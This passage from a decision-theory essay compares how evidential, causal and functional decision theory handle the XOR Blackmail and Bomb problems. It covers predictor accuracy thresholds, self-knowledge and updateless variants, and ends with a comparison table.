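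- **He foresees her slips.** If she receives a letter and then refuses by accident, he foresaw the refusal and sent the letter because she has termites. Refusing is worth −$1,000,000, so she pays.
- **He forecasts only her settled choice.** He sent the letter because she is a payer with a clean house. An accidental refusal costs nothing and paying costs $1,000, so EDT tells her to refuse.

In the second case, paying can't remain her settled policy. If she has settled on refusing, the letter means she has termites, and paying would only add $1,000 to her losses. EDT therefore recommends refusing, as CDT and FDT do.

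The tickle defence leads to the same result if self-knowledge screens off her act from the forecast. Paying looks better only while refusing raises her credence in termites by more than 0.1 percentage points, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. On Huttegger's account, further deliberation can eliminate this increase, so she would end up refusing. Demski's doubt about whether Fallenstein's investor could reason this way applies to her too.

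So an EDT agent that knows its policy may pay or refuse. A critic who says simply that "EDT pays" assumes that the predictor knows something about the agent's act that the agent doesn't.

### Stronger theories and weaker predictors

The only special treatment of impossible suppositions that FDT needs here is an arrow from the decision function to the forecast. Nothing justifies an arrow from the function to the termites. CDT also refuses to pay, so the case is no reason to prefer FDT to CDT. Updateless EDT refuses too, because it compares average losses before the letter arrives. The case is therefore an objection to the form of EDT that conditions on the letter before choosing.

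Soares's correspondent suspected that the problem arose only because the predictor was perfect. Soares replied that the case works at 99% accuracy, and even at 51% if termites cost enough compared with the payment. We can check the 99% case by assuming that the predictor misjudges payers and refusers equally often. With q = 1%, a payer who receives the letter has a 0.01% chance of termites, and a refuser who receives it has a 50% chance. EDT therefore values paying at about −$1,100 and refusing at −$500,000. The paying policy still loses $980 more on average than the refusing policy.

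When the predictor is 51% accurate and q = 1%, refusing raises the probability of termites by slightly less than 0.1 percentage points, so EDT refuses. EDT pays if the accuracy is 52%, or if it is 51% and termites are as likely as not. So XOR Blackmail, unlike Bomb, doesn't require an extraordinarily accurate predictor or an agent who is extraordinarily sure that the story is true.

### The checks side by side

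An EDT agent takes Right and pays, a CDT agent takes Right and refuses, and an updateless FDT agent takes Left and refuses.

| Check | Bomb | XOR Blackmail | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Advice favours Right. Policy favours Left if L is below $10²⁶. | Advice favours paying under EDT and refusing under CDT. Policy favours refusing. | Which standard measures rationality |
| Payoffs depend only on policy | Yes, if we say what the simulation sees | Yes | Whether choices in situations that never arise should count |
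| Coherence, options and self-endorsement | Coherent, with equal options. CDT would bind itself to Left before the simulation. | Coherent, with equal options. EDT would bind itself to refuse before the letter. | Whether wanting to bind oneself counts against a theory |
| Calibration | Passes the observation test. Under the stricter test, CDT may recommend either box. | Passes the observation test. Under the stricter test, EDT may pay or refuse. | Which test to use, and how to count imaginary occurrences |
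| Self-knowledge | The verdicts don't depend on hidden motives | EDT may refuse if the agent knows its policy | Whether the agent can know everything the forecast relies on |
| Strongest form of the theory | Left requires updateless FDT and a forecast that depends on the decision function | Updateless EDT refuses | Which versions count as FDT and EDT |
| Physics and error rates | With life worth $10 million, Left loses if errors exceed one in 100,000 or initial doubts exceed one in 50,000 | At q = 1%, EDT pays if the predictor is 52% accurate | Whether an agent may doubt the description it receives |
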